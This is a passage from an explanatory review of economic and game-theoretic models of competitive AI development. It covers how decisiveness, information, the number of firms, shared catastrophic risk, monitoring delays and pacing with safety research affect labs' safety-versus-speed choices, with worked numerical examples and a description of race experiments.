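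Safety research can reduce the risk of catastrophe even if firms use part of the benefit to go faster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* considers three AI laboratories in a race with a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. If safety research became 25 per cent more productive and the laboratories kept the same speed, that probability would fall to 63 per cent. Because they speed up in response, it falls only to 66 per cent. These figures illustrate a scenario and do not estimate the actual risk.

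### When a small lead decides the race

Whether the leader or the laggard creates more danger depends partly on how reliably the better technology wins. Under Armstrong and colleagues' rule, even the smallest lead in score guarantees victory. Emery, Park and Trager (2022) object to this rule in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* because real progress depends on luck and on which approach works. They instead let the chance of winning rise with the lead, at a rate they call the decisiveness of the race, m.

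In the standard formula of this kind, a team with a given lead in score wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−m × lead)).

A lead of 0.1 gives a 52.5 per cent chance of winning at m = 1 and a 73 per cent chance at m = 10, and makes victory almost certain at m = 100. A small cut in safety can therefore improve a team's chance of winning much more when m is high. For two equally capable teams with an enmity of 1, the formula implies an equilibrium safety level of 2/m, so the probability of disaster is 50 per cent at m = 4 and 80 per cent at m = 10.

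Revealing capabilities makes teams compete harder if they turn out to be close and less if they turn out to be far apart. The table shows an example with two teams, μ = 1 and an enmity of 1, in which only the winner's safety matters.

| What the teams know | Disaster probability if any lead wins | Disaster probability at m = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 25% |
| They are equally capable | 100% | 50% |
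| They are as far apart as possible | 0% | 15% |

At m = 4, two teams with the largest possible gap are safer than two teams that know nothing. The leader takes complete precautions, so the only danger comes from the laggard, which takes few and still wins 22 per cent of the time. If any lead were enough to win, the same race would be perfectly safe, which means a less decisive race is sometimes more dangerous. Emery and colleagues therefore claim only that more decisive races are at least as dangerous under most conditions.

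In this example, averaged over all possible gaps at m = 4, public knowledge still raises the probability of disaster from 25 per cent under complete ignorance to about 43 per cent. Emery and colleagues mainly compare public knowledge with the case where each team knows only its own capability, and find that public knowledge is more dangerous only in highly decisive races. In less decisive races, teams that know they are far apart become much more careful, while teams that are unsure of their position keep taking risks.

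They also drop the assumption that a loser does no harm. If the overall danger depends on both teams' precautions, it rises as the loser's precautions count for more, partly because the loser is usually the weaker team, which cuts more corners. Each team also relies on the other's precautions, much as countries rely on each other to reduce carbon emissions.

This version seems closer to the AI industry, where several firms' models are in use at once and a model can still do harm when a competitor has a better one. It is harder to say how decisive the AI race is. The OECD finds that a leading model typically keeps its position for only a few months, which suggests that small leads are not very decisive for long. But if each new model helps to build the next, a small lead could grow. The probability of catastrophe in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* depends heavily on how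 much a head start counts. It is 75 per cent in the main case, 49 per cent if a head start counts for half as much, and 81 per cent if it counts for twice as much.

### Racing for a prize with a negative value

Safety work takes computers and researchers that a firm could use to move faster. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, firms divide their resources between speed and safety as they race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at or above human level. Putting more resources into speed raises a firm's chance of getting there first, while putting more into safety lowers the probability that AGI ends in "doom" but delays its arrival. If more firms share the same total resources, the industry devotes a larger share to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

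Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn also find a critical market size above which firms race even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. Below that size, a firm can expect to gain from achieving it.

A simplified contest, much cruder than the economists' model, shows how this can happen. Suppose n firms have equal resources, and each firm's chance of winning is proportional to the cube of what it spends on speed. If the winner has spent a fraction f of its resources on speed, its technology causes a disaster with probability f. Success is worth 1 to the winner and nothing to the others, and a disaster costs every firm 1. In equilibrium,

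f/(1 − f) = 1.5 × (1 − 1/n).

| Number of firms | Resources spent on speed, and disaster probability | Expected value if the firm wins | Expected value if a rival wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43% | +0.14 | −0.43 |
| 3 | 50% | 0 | −0.50 |
| 4 | 53% | −0.06 | −0.53 |
| 10 | 57% | −0.15 | −0.57 |

The critical size here is three firms. With four, even the winner's expected payoff is negative, but a firm that drops out does worse. If its three rivals carry on as before, its expected payoff is −0.53 outside the race and −0.41 inside it. As Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), a catastrophe hurts a firm whether or not it is in the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

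The argument holds only if a firm's withdrawal does little to reduce the danger, because a firm that could stop the whole race by leaving would do so once the prize had a negative value. The argument also requires that firms outside the race suffer as much as those in it. This is true of human extinction but not of an ordinary product disaster, where a firm that stays out has no liability.

Bueno de Mesquita suggests this could explain why some AI executives ask for regulation while investing billions in development. A common rule would relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety in order to keep up with rivals, so a purely self-interested firm might support one. But this pressure also exists below the critical size. In the two-firm row, each firm expects to lose 0.14 before the winner is known, even though the winner can expect a gain. Support for regulation therefore doesn't show that executives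 think the prize has a negative value.

Giving each firm more resources, such as computing power, always brings AGI closer, but it has opposite effects on the danger above and below the critical size. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because developers can then put more into safety as well as capability. Limiting computing power could therefore make development less safe in a concentrated industry. Dziuda suggests combining fewer competitors with more support for those that remain.

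The economists expect competitors to slow down if one firm can credibly commit to a slower and safer approach, and they think a public project that put safety first could have a similar effect on private firms. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* is less encouraging about races with many firms. In a race between N laboratories, if one becomes slightly more careful, the others slow down only if the prize for winning is more than N(N − 2) times what each laboratory has at stake regardless of who wins. Otherwise they speed up. The condition always holds with two laboratories, but with four the prize must be more than eight times that stake.

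### Why the models disagree about a third competitor

A year before that joint paper, Polborn (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finding that two competitors are the worst case and that each additional one makes the outcome safer.

Polborn's developers each decide how tightly to restrict their technology. Looser restrictions make it more powerful, but a catastrophe occurs if anyone goes beyond a threshold that nobody knows in advance. The danger therefore depends only on the least careful developer. If no catastrophe occurs, the developers compete for a prize worth π to the most eager of them, while a catastrophe costs everyone 1. The exponent α measures how strongly the contest favours the most powerful technology. When each loosening adds equally to the danger, the probability of catastrophe in the best equilibrium is

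1/(1 + [N²/(N − 1)] × (1 + π/N)/(απ)).

If the prize is worth a tenth as much as avoiding the catastrophe (π = 0.1) and α is 3, two developers accept a 6.7 per cent risk of catastrophe. If α is 30, they accept a 42 per cent risk. A decisive contest can make developers take very large risks even if they care little about winning.

The table compares Polborn's result for α = 30 with two other results. The column for Armstrong and colleagues assumes that no team knows any team's capability, μ is 2 and enmity is 1. The models measure different disasters, so only the direction of change within each column can be compared.

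| Competitors | Armstrong and colleagues | *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* | Polborn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 53% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 75% | 39% |
| 4 | 50% | 81% | 35% |
| 5 | 60% | 81% | 32% |

The disagreement comes from what a firm expects to lose when it cuts safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a cut causes a disaster only if the team that made it wins. A team with many rivals seldom wins, so it has less reason to worry about its own precautions. In Polborn's model, catastrophe strikes if any developer pushes its technology too far, even if another developer would have won. Adding rivals makes a slightly more powerful technology less likely to be enough to win, without reducing the danger a developer faces from its own decision.

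Much the same assumption affects the results in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The figures above hold the industry's total danger at a given speed constant, so each laboratory contributes a smaller share as others enter. If each laboratory instead adds a fixed amount of danger, the incentive to race is strongest with three laboratories and weakens as more enter. Total danger still rises in the cases the paper calculates, because more laboratories could cause a catastrophe.

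Polborn's result also depends on developers reaching the best of several equilibria. Everyone being completely reckless is always an equilibrium, because nobody can reduce the danger by being careful alone. Even in the best equilibrium, the most eager developer determines how much risk everyone takes. A third firm could therefore make the race more dangerous if it were more eager to win than the first two.

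Even in Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding teams can reduce the risk of disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, with μ = 5 and enmity = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the probability of disaster from 3 to 1.3 per cent. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

### Near and distant prizes

In all these models, developers work out their best choice in advance. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, instead assume that developers copy whatever has worked well for others, and study which behaviour spreads through a population of 100.

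Developers meet in pairs and race through W rounds of work. Each round brings some revenue, and the first to complete them all wins a much larger prize, B. A careful developer pays for safety work in every round. A reckless one saves that cost and works v times as fast, but loses everything it has earned with probability p.

If the prize is near, it outweighs the revenue from each round. Two careful developers then split the prize after W rounds, so each earns B/(2W) per round. Two reckless ones finish sooner and earn vB/(2W) per round, which they keep with probability 1 − p. Both would be better off careful if v(1 − p) is below 1, or

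p > 1 − 1/v.

With v = 1.5, this means a risk above 33 per cent. But a reckless developer beats a careful one to the whole prize. Against an opponent who is equally likely to be careful or reckless, recklessness earns three times as much as it would against reckless opponents half of the time and nobody otherwise, while care earns something only against careful opponents. Care therefore pays better only if 3v(1 − p) is below 1, or

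p > 1 − 1/(3v),

which is 78 per cent. Between 33 and 78 per cent, recklessness spreads although all developers would earn more if they were careful. This is the risk-dominance test that also applied to the self-fulfilling race in Choi and colleagues' model.

The 78 per cent threshold assumes that the careful developer gets nothing even if its reckless rival has a disaster. If the careful developer could then finish the work and take the prize, the threshold would fall to 54 per cent. Recklessness would still spread, but over a much smaller range of risks.

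Reciprocity does not help when the prize is near. Han and colleagues include a third type of developer that is careful in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. Against a reckless opponent, it falls behind in the first round and never catches up, so the opponent takes the whole prize.

If the prize is distant, the revenue from each round matters more. In one example, each round is worth 4, safety costs 1 and the prize is 10,000. Over 100 rounds the prize is worth 100 per round, but over a million rounds it is worth only 0.01. In the longer race, two careful developers each earn about 4/2 − 1 = 1 per round. Two reckless ones each earn 2(1 − p) if nobody detects and punishes them, so both do better by being careful when p is above 50 per cent.

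A developer that starts out careful and then copies its opponent now earns almost as much as a reckless opponent, because it loses very little by being careful in the first round. When it meets another developer like itself, both stay careful and earn more. Reciprocity can therefore protect safety at nearly every level of risk where both developers do better by being careful. A developer that is careful whatever its opponent does loses ground in every round, so it does well only when the risk is higher. But if regulators often catch reckless developers, unconditional care does better than reciprocity, because a developer that copies recklessness is penalized too.

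Han and colleagues conclude that policy should sometimes encourage risk-taking when the risk of disaster is lower. However, they measure welfare by the developers' average payoff. They get similar results when a disaster also hurts the other participants in the race, but counting harm to the wider public would justify caution at lower risks than their results suggest. Their model also assumes that successful behaviour spreads by imitation, which suits an industry with many developers better than a race between two firms.

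Reciprocity requires developers to see whether their rivals are being careful. Armstrong and colleagues' warning is about information on capability, so the two results are compatible. A firm that published its safety practices but not how close it was to finishing could make reciprocity possible without revealing to its rivals that a small cut in safety would win the race.

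## Races in which a disaster would hurt both firms

An unsafe release by one firm can also hurt its rival. A bad accident might lead governments to ban the whole technology, and the worst disasters that AI researchers worry about would harm everyone. Whether a shared danger slows a race, and whether a greater danger slows it more, depends largely on what each firm expects the other to do.

Suppose two firms compete for a market worth 100. If both wait until the product is safe, they get 50 each. If only one releases early, it takes the whole market, and if both do, they split it. An early release by either or both also gives each firm an expected loss of x. The table gives one firm's payoff.

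| | Rival waits | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| Firm waits | 50 | −x |
| Firm releases early | 100 − x | 50 − x |

If the rival releases early, the firm loses x whether it releases early or waits, so releasing early is better by 50 however large x is. If the rival waits, the firm gets 100 − x by releasing early and 50 by waiting, so waiting is better once x exceeds 50.

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when x is below 50. When x is above 50, it has two equilibria, one in which both firms race and one in which both wait. At x = 60, each firm loses 10 if both race and earns 50 if both wait.

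A greater danger still discourages a race, because a firm must think its rival is more likely to release early before it does so itself. At x = 60, a firm should release early if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is more than one-sixth. The threshold rises to one half at x = 100 and 90 per cent at x = 500. But a race remains an equilibrium at every value of x.

### When the danger cancels out

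Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a shared danger does nothing to deter a race. Two players, which could be states or companies, compete to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost I and, if the AGI is safe, keeps a share k of its value V. The other player gets the rest. If the AGI is unsafe, which has probability λ, each player loses M. The leader expects

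k(1 − λ)V − λM − I,

and the follower expects

(1 − k)(1 − λ)V − λM.

The expected loss λM is the same for the leader and the follower, so it cancels when a player compares the two positions. Leading is better than following once V exceeds I/[(2k − 1)(1 − λ)], which does not depend on M. But the leader's expected payoff is positive only once V exceeds (I + λM)/[k(1 − λ)], which rises with M. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region" because players there deploy AGI even though they expect to lose by it.

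Suppose the winner takes everything (k = 1), with λ = 0.2, I = 10 and M = 100. Leading is better than following once V exceeds 12.5, but the leader expects a loss until V reaches 37.5. At V = 25, the leader's expected payoff is −10 and the follower's is −20. If M rises to 400, the first threshold stays at 12.5 and the second rises to 112.5. A larger M therefore makes more deployments unprofitable, but does not make any of them happen earlier.

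Even a player that waited until its own payoff was positive would deploy too early to benefit the two players jointly, because it would ignore its rival's equal loss. With M = 100, their joint payoff is positive only when V is above 62.5. Tan's remedies would increase the leader's loss from an unsafe deployment or give the follower more of the prize.

Comparing the leader with the follower makes sense only if one player is about to deploy. At V = 25, a player whose rival will hold back can also hold back and lose nothing, which is better than deploying and getting −10. The same is true throughout the suicide region, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium there, as it is in the first game when x is above 50. Tan excludes this outcome by treating the opponent's acceleration as "the default" in a race that is already under way. Tan also bases the thresholds on payoffs at the moment of deployment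 and leaves the value of continued waiting to future research.

The same assumption lies behind Tan's contrast with nuclear deterrence. In a nuclear standoff, a country that does not strike first survives as long as its adversary does not strike either, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. The adversary holds back because it fears retaliation. In Tan's AGI race, a player that falls behind cannot retaliate, so its rival lacks this reason to wait. This difference separates the two cases, and the size of the disaster has little to do with it.

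Tan also predicts that a limited AI disaster, a "warning shot", would not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. This follows if everyone expects the others to carry on. But in the first game, if the warning shot raised both firms' estimate of x from 40 to 60, waiting together would become an equilibrium.

A greater danger does speed up the race in one case, when a player thinks its rival's AGI is more likely to be unsafe than its own. If the player puts the probability at 20 per cent for its own AGI and 25 per cent for its rival's, leading also spares it an expected loss of 0.05M, which Tan calls a "saviour premium". With M = 100, the player now prefers to lead once V exceeds 6.25 instead of 12.5, and with M = 200 it prefers to lead at any positive V. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI.

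The trouble arises when both players believe they are the safer one, since they cannot both be right. If the less safe player accepted that it was less safe, it would wait until V reached 20 when M = 100, and longer if M were higher. The danger would then help the safer player go first.

### Disasters that do not cancel

The loss x drops out of the first game because of two assumptions. One is that a disaster hurts a firm that waited as badly as it hurts the firm that caused it. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's argument also depends on this assumption. If x were above 100 and a firm that waited suffered only half the loss, waiting would be better even against a rival that released early.

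The other assumption is that a second release adds no danger to the first. Suppose each early release has a 10 per cent probability of causing a disaster that costs each firm 600, an expected loss of 60. A second release adds nothing to this loss if the two technologies are identical, but adds 54 if they are unrelated. In the unrelated case, the added loss exceeds the 50 a firm gains by also releasing early, so waiting is the better choice whatever the rival does, and neither firm races.

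Even a very small correlation ρ restores the race, because the second release adds an expected loss of 54 × (1 − ρ), which is below 50 once ρ exceeds about 0.07. If each firm would lose 2,000 in a disaster, they race only when ρ is above 0.72. A shared danger can therefore prevent a race, but it has to be very large if the firms' technologies are as similar as those of the leading AI companies seem to be.

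### Restraint as a second equilibrium

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND, an American research organisation, reaches a more hopeful conclusion than Tan from a very similar model. The two players represent the United States and China. Each country chooses between a normal and an accelerated programme. The first to develop AGI gets A and the second gets B. If either accelerates, both bear an expected cost, which corresponds to x.

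If only one country accelerates, the cautious one still has some chance, w, of arriving first. Accelerating alone therefore brings a gain of

(1/2 − w)(A − B).

If this gain exceeds x, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller than x, mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both equilibria.

With A = 100, B = 0 and w close to zero, the dividing line is 50, and the model reduces to the first game. The line falls to 20 if the cautious country still wins 30 per cent of the time, and to 12 if the loser also gets 40 by adopting the winner's technology. Restraint becomes possible at a much lower level of danger when speed matters less or the loser gets more.

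In Abraham and colleagues' model, as in Tan's, the cost of a disaster cancels out for a country whose rival accelerates. The country bears that cost whatever it does, so it accelerates however great the danger. Tan analyses a player that expects its rival to go ahead, and Abraham and colleagues also analyse one that expects its rival to wait. They agree on the payoffs but disagree about which situation occurs in practice.

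Abraham and colleagues assume that both firms assess the danger the same way. If one firm in the first game thought x was 60 and the other thought it was 40, the less worried firm would release early in any case, and the other would follow. This is much like Choi and colleagues' model, where a cautious firm follows a less careful one when k is high.

In another version, the countries choose again in every round, and AGI has some chance of arriving in each. Suppose that chance is 10 per cent, acceleration doesn't affect income in the meantime, and once one country accelerates, both do so permanently. With A = 100, B = 0 and w near zero, the country that accelerates first gets one round's head start, which gives it a 10 per cent chance of an extra 50. But it also accepts the full danger, because AGI will now arrive under acceleration. Restraint is therefore an equilibrium when x exceeds 5,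 a tenth of the earlier threshold.

The improvement depends on how soon the rival notices. If it takes five rounds to notice, x must exceed about 20, and if it never notices, the threshold goes back to 50. Higher income from accelerating would also raise both thresholds.

### Stopping where the rival can see it

Fudenberg and Koh's model of development centres on how each firm responds to its rival. The two firms advance at the same speed, a firm that stops cannot start again, and the hazard ends once both have stopped.

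Advancing for another month raises all of a firm's later profits by some percentage, but also carries some probability of losing them all. The firm should stop once the rate at which advancing raises these profits falls below the hazard rate, h. The discount rate doesn't affect this comparison because the growth and the risk of loss apply to the same future profits.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, each year of development raises the value of the prize by 30 per cent. A firm that pulls ahead of a level rival also gains market share, which at first adds another 50 per cent a year to its profit. The hazard starts at 0.2 a year and grows at a continuous rate of 40 per cent a year. A firm therefore has a reason to continue until the hazard reaches 0.8, which takes 3.5 years. Two firms acting together would ignore market share, compare the hazard with the 30 per cent alone, and stop after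 one year.

Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm can see the other stop, there is no equilibrium in which the race continues past the 3.5-year mark. If both firms reach that mark and one stops, the other stops at once, because even the gain from pulling ahead of a rival that stands still no longer outweighs the hazard. Each firm therefore knows that by stopping it would end the danger for both, whereas in the first game a firm that waited could do nothing about a rival that released.

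If the race reaches the 3.5-year ceiling, the probability that a disaster has already happened is 78 per cent, compared with 22 per cent at the point where the two firms would jointly choose to stop. A firm whose rival never started would still advance for 1.9 years, and Fudenberg and Koh show that every equilibrium lasts at least that long. For a race of this intensity, they calculate an equilibrium in which both firms continue to the ceiling.

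In this model, then, a greater danger does shorten the race. The table applies their formula to different starting hazards.

| Hazard at the start (a year) | Race lasts at most | Disaster probability by then | Firms acting together stop after | Disaster probability by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.2 years | 83% | 2.7 years | 39% |
| 0.2 | 3.5 years | 78% | 1.0 year | 22% |
| 0.4 | 1.7 years | 63% | at once | 0% |
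| 0.8 | no race | 0% | at once | 0% |

A technology that starts out more dangerous is less likely to end in disaster, because the firms stop at the same level of hazard however dangerous the technology was at first, and they reach that level sooner. The worst case is a technology that looks fairly safe for several years while the firms become used to advancing.

All this assumes that stopping removes the danger. If what the firms have already built stays dangerous, the result can reverse. The firm should then compare its profit growth with h′/(r + h), where h is the hazard, h′ is how fast it is rising, and r is the discount rate. Only the increase in danger counts, because the firm faces the present level whether it stops or not.

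A firm whose profit grows by 30 per cent a year, with a discount rate of 10 per cent and the hazard from the second row of the table, stops after one year. If it also faces a constant hazard of 0.1 a year, it continues for 2.7 years. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect, because a firm with poor prospects of survival has little to protect. If profit grew by 80 per cent a year, the firms in the example would never stop.

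Both versions could plausibly describe AI, depending on the danger. Stopping development short of an unknown threshold removes the danger that a new model will cross it and escape control, but stopping does not remove the danger that somebody will misuse models already in circulation.

### Slow news and distrust

A firm that halts development inside its own laboratories may struggle to prove that it has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh therefore assume that its rival learns of the halt only after a random delay. During the delay, the firm that stopped falls behind and the danger continues.

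In their example, the hazard of disaster is constant at 1 a year. A firm's own progress raises its profit by 50 per cent a year, its rival's progress lowers it by 25 per cent a year, and the discount rate is 10 per cent. If both firms stopped at once, each would have a safe income worth ten years of current profit. If both raced until disaster struck, each would have an income worth 1.18 years of current profit. If one firm stopped and its rival never found out, the firm that stopped would have an income worth 0.74 years of current profit.

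Racing forever is an equilibrium if the news takes more than 15 years on average to arrive. With faster news, every equilibrium ends with the firms stopping. The threshold is this long, even though the expected wait for a disaster is only one year, because a safe income is worth much more than the race. A firm should therefore stop even if its rival has only a one in sixteen chance of finding out before a disaster. If the technology is less dangerous, the news must arrive sooner to rule out racing forever. By the same formula, the average delay must be below 7 years at a hazard of 0.6 a year, but can be up to 35 years at a hazard of 2.

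The problem is smaller when news is faster. Each firm would rather be the second to stop, so both may continue a little longer than they should. Fudenberg and Koh show that, when news is fast, the expected overrun is at most roughly proportional to the delay.

Distrust does more damage. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be of a kind that never stops, whatever the danger. With an average delay of two years in the same example, the outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is rational:

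- Below about 9 per cent, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster.
- Between 9 and 17 per cent, rational firms may stop together at once or race forever, depending on what they expect.
- Above 17 per cent, a firm gains by stopping first if its rival seems determined to hold out. If each thinks the other is 50 per cent likely to be rational, two rational firms race forever with a probability of at most 4 per cent.

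Greater danger again makes restraint easier. The firms in this example need little trust in each other to hold back because the danger is extreme. At a hazard of 0.6 a year, the firms race in every equilibrium unless each thinks the other is at least 38 per cent likely to be rational.

When trust is low, faster news of whether a rival has stopped can make things worse. Suppose each firm gives its rival an 8 per cent chance of being rational. If the news takes three years on average to arrive, the two can still stop together. If it takes one year they cannot, because each would rather keep racing for the shorter time needed to confirm that the other has stopped. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about seven months. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore destroy an agreement to stop on the same day.

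### Keeping pace with safety research

Real firms can slow down without stopping, and can speed up again. In September 2026 Amodei called for AI companies to slow development so that safety research could catch up, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon expressed support. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh's second model, examines whether firms would slow down without a government forcing them to.

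Each firm chooses a development speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g below 1. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only when the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle. A firm's profit rises at rate a with its own progress and falls at the smaller rate b with its rival's.

The paper compares both firms racing at full speed with a pattern it calls pacing. In pacing, the firms keep level with safety research, and whichever is ahead normally lets the other catch up before moving on.

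Take first a hazard that jumps to h as soon as the leader passes the safe level and then stays there. When two level firms race, their profits grow at a − b, but they face the hazard h. When they pace, profits grow at only g(a − b), and they face no hazard. Racing together is therefore worth more if

h < (1 − g)(a − b).

Pacing cannot last in that case, because either firm can guarantee itself at least the value of a joint race by racing. Threatening to retaliate does not help, since retaliating would mean racing.

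The second cut-off concerns a firm slightly ahead of a rival that will race whatever happens. If the leader slows to the pace of safety research, it gives up profit growth of (1 − g)a but avoids the hazard until its rival catches up. The leader keeps racing if h is below (1 − g)a and slows down if h is above it.

With a = 2, b = 1 and g = 1/2, the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1, or hazards of 5 and 10 per cent a year if one unit of time is a decade. Of the two patterns, only racing is an equilibrium below 5 per cent. Between 5 and 10 per cent both are, and above 10 per cent only pacing is. If the hazard grows as the leader moves further beyond the safe level, the same cut-offs apply to an "effective hazard", the constant hazard at which racing would be worth as much as it is under the growing one.

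In the middle range, firms can sincerely want to slow down and still race. In the paper's example, the effective hazard is 9 per cent a year and one firm leads by a year of full-speed work. If the leader races, it expects to earn the equivalent of 3.45 years of its current profit. If it lets its rival catch up and both then pace, it expects to earn 3.70. But if the rival keeps racing after catching up, the leader can expect only 3.40, so it would have done better not to slow down.

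Faster safety research lowers both cut-offs. At g = 0.9, firms that keep pace with safety research give up very little speed, so the cut-offs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Fiercer competition lowers only the lower cut-off. If b rises from 1 to 1.5, that cut-off falls from 0.5 to 0.25 because firms gain less when both race. Pacing then becomes possible at lower hazards, but racing remains possible at every hazard where it was before.

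The firms also have to slow down in time. With a constant hazard of 9 per cent a year and the paper's discount rate of 30 per cent, two level firms that have raced past the safe level for more than about 15 months would rather keep racing than pause until safety research catches up. With a hazard of 20 per cent a year, the limit is almost three years. The high-hazard case is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because in the pacing equilibrium, firms that are already too far ahead of safety research keep racing.

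### Models that rivals cannot see

An AI company can develop a stronger model for months before outsiders know about it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* represents this as a fixed delay before an internal model becomes public. A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead during this delay, and its rival then responds too late to catch up.

The paper gives a formula for the longest lag at which pacing is still possible. The table shows the results for the numbers above, again with a constant hazard beyond the safe level.

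| Hazard beyond the safe level (a year) | Longest lag at which firms can pace |
|---|---|
| below 5% | none |
| 6% | 11 months |
| 7% | 2.0 years |
| 8% | 3.5 years |
| 9% | 6.1 years |
| 10% or more | no limit |

Secrecy matters most when the danger is barely large enough to make restraint worthwhile. When the danger is greater, a firm would not enjoy a secret lead for long enough to justify taking it. The exact lags mean little because they depend on invented growth rates.

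With any lag, both firms racing is also an equilibrium, however high the hazard. The reason is the same cancellation as in the first game. If the firms are level and the rival will race regardless, a firm that slows down loses its profits without reducing the danger. Without a lag, a high hazard rules out the race, because a plan to race must also make sense for a firm that gets ahead, and a leader can reduce the danger by slowing down.

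The paper concludes that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to an outside evaluator with staff inside the company. Armstrong and colleagues found that information about capability can increase the danger, but the teams in their model choose a level of safety once and cannot respond to a rival's next move. In this paper's model, information helps because rivals can respond. The paper assumes that internal models cannot do harm before they become public. If they can, a lag before release hides some of the danger as well as the lead.

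### How much each motive contributes

Firms may race because they are impatient, because they ignore the harm to their rivals, or because they want to win. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* separates these motives for three laboratories. A catastrophe caused by any one of them would destroy what all three have at stake. Because each laboratory's research adds to the danger, the danger still has some effect on its decisions, but each considers only its own loss.

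In the paper's model, a laboratory will accept an extra month of delay only if it reduces the cumulative hazard by enough. When the probability of catastrophe is small, a reduction of 1 per cent lowers that probability by slightly less than one percentage point. Under a rule that set the same pace for everyone, the laboratories would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.25 per cent, which compensates them for receiving their profits later. A racing laboratory requires three times as much, or 0.75 per cent, because it counts only a third of the benefit of its own restraint. The contest for the prize adds another 7.5 percentage points, which brings the total to about 8.3 per cent.

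Removing one motive at a time shows what this does to the risk.

| | Computing power used for capability research | Time to highly advanced AI | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing with all motives | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Each counts its own danger in full, contest remains | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

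Removing the contest closes 91 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule if it happens before the firms take full account of the danger they cause, but only 39 per cent of the same gap if it happens afterwards. The average is 65 per cent.

The motives multiply each other, so the share of the race attributed to the contest depends on the order in which they are considered. For example, a laboratory that counts only a third of the danger gives every private gain from speed, including the gain from winning, three times as much weight relative to the danger.

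The contest also looks less dominant when the technology is less dangerous. If full-speed development has a 25 per cent probability of catastrophe instead of 75 per cent, removing the contest first closes 69 per cent of the gap, and removing it second closes 20 per cent. The average is 44 per cent, so ignoring the danger to others contributes more than the contest does.

These shares do not measure what drives real companies, because the paper assumes that racing laboratories use half their computing power for capability research and then sets the strength of the contest to produce that figure. Patience and shared danger explain little of this behaviour, so the contest has to account for the rest. If the catastrophe probability at full speed is below about 12 per cent, no strength of contest reproduces the assumed behaviour.

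With the same numbers, one careful laboratory seems able to do little alone. If one of the three cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two still compete with each other and reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction the three could achieve by slowing down together.

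## Evidence from experiments and real races

Researchers can test a model in a laboratory by paying people according to its rules and seeing whether they behave as it predicts. To test it against real races, researchers have to work out what the competitors stood to gain. This is hardest for AI companies, because almost everything they did in 2025 and 2026 has more than one plausible explanation.

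### Investing before a rival can

Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2010), in *Preemption Games*, tested whether people invest earlier when a rival could invest first. They had 72 students watch the value of an investment fluctuate around a rising trend. A student who invested received the current value minus a private cost of between 50 and 80. The opportunity could also vanish without warning, on average after about half a minute in one version and just over a minute in the other. In some rounds each student had an opportunity to themselves, while in others three students competed for one and only the first to invest earned anything.

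In the 2008 working-paper version, Anderson and colleagues report that lone students typically invested at a value of about 80 if opportunities tended to vanish quickly and about 87 if they tended to last. With two rivals, students invested at about 66 or 67 in both cases. Competition made them invest sooner and ignore how long the opportunity was likely to last, much as it can remove a firm's reason to wait in Weeds's model. The student with the lowest cost won about 80 per cent of the time.

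But students without rivals also invested too early. For a student with a cost of 65, the most profitable policy was to wait until the value reached about 98 in the first version of the experiment and 117 in the second. With rivals, the equilibrium is to invest at about 70. A forecast that took the thresholds with and without rivals from theory would therefore exaggerate the effect of competition, because people give up much of the value of waiting even when nobody can overtake them.

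The competing students invested even sooner as they gained practice. Over 25 rounds, the profit they required before investing fell from about 7 points to 4 in the first version, and from about 8 to below 3 in the second. The experiment supports the theory of preemption, but investing too soon only reduced the students' profit, so it cannot show how people race when haste is dangerous.

### A race with safe and unsafe choices

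*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an experiment that adds a danger to the race. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online and paired them to play companies in a technology race. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, with 2.4 instead of 1 against a safe opponent and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. After the fifth round and each later one, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending. The player who had taken more steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them.

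The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out everything it had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Only this maximum differed between groups of players.

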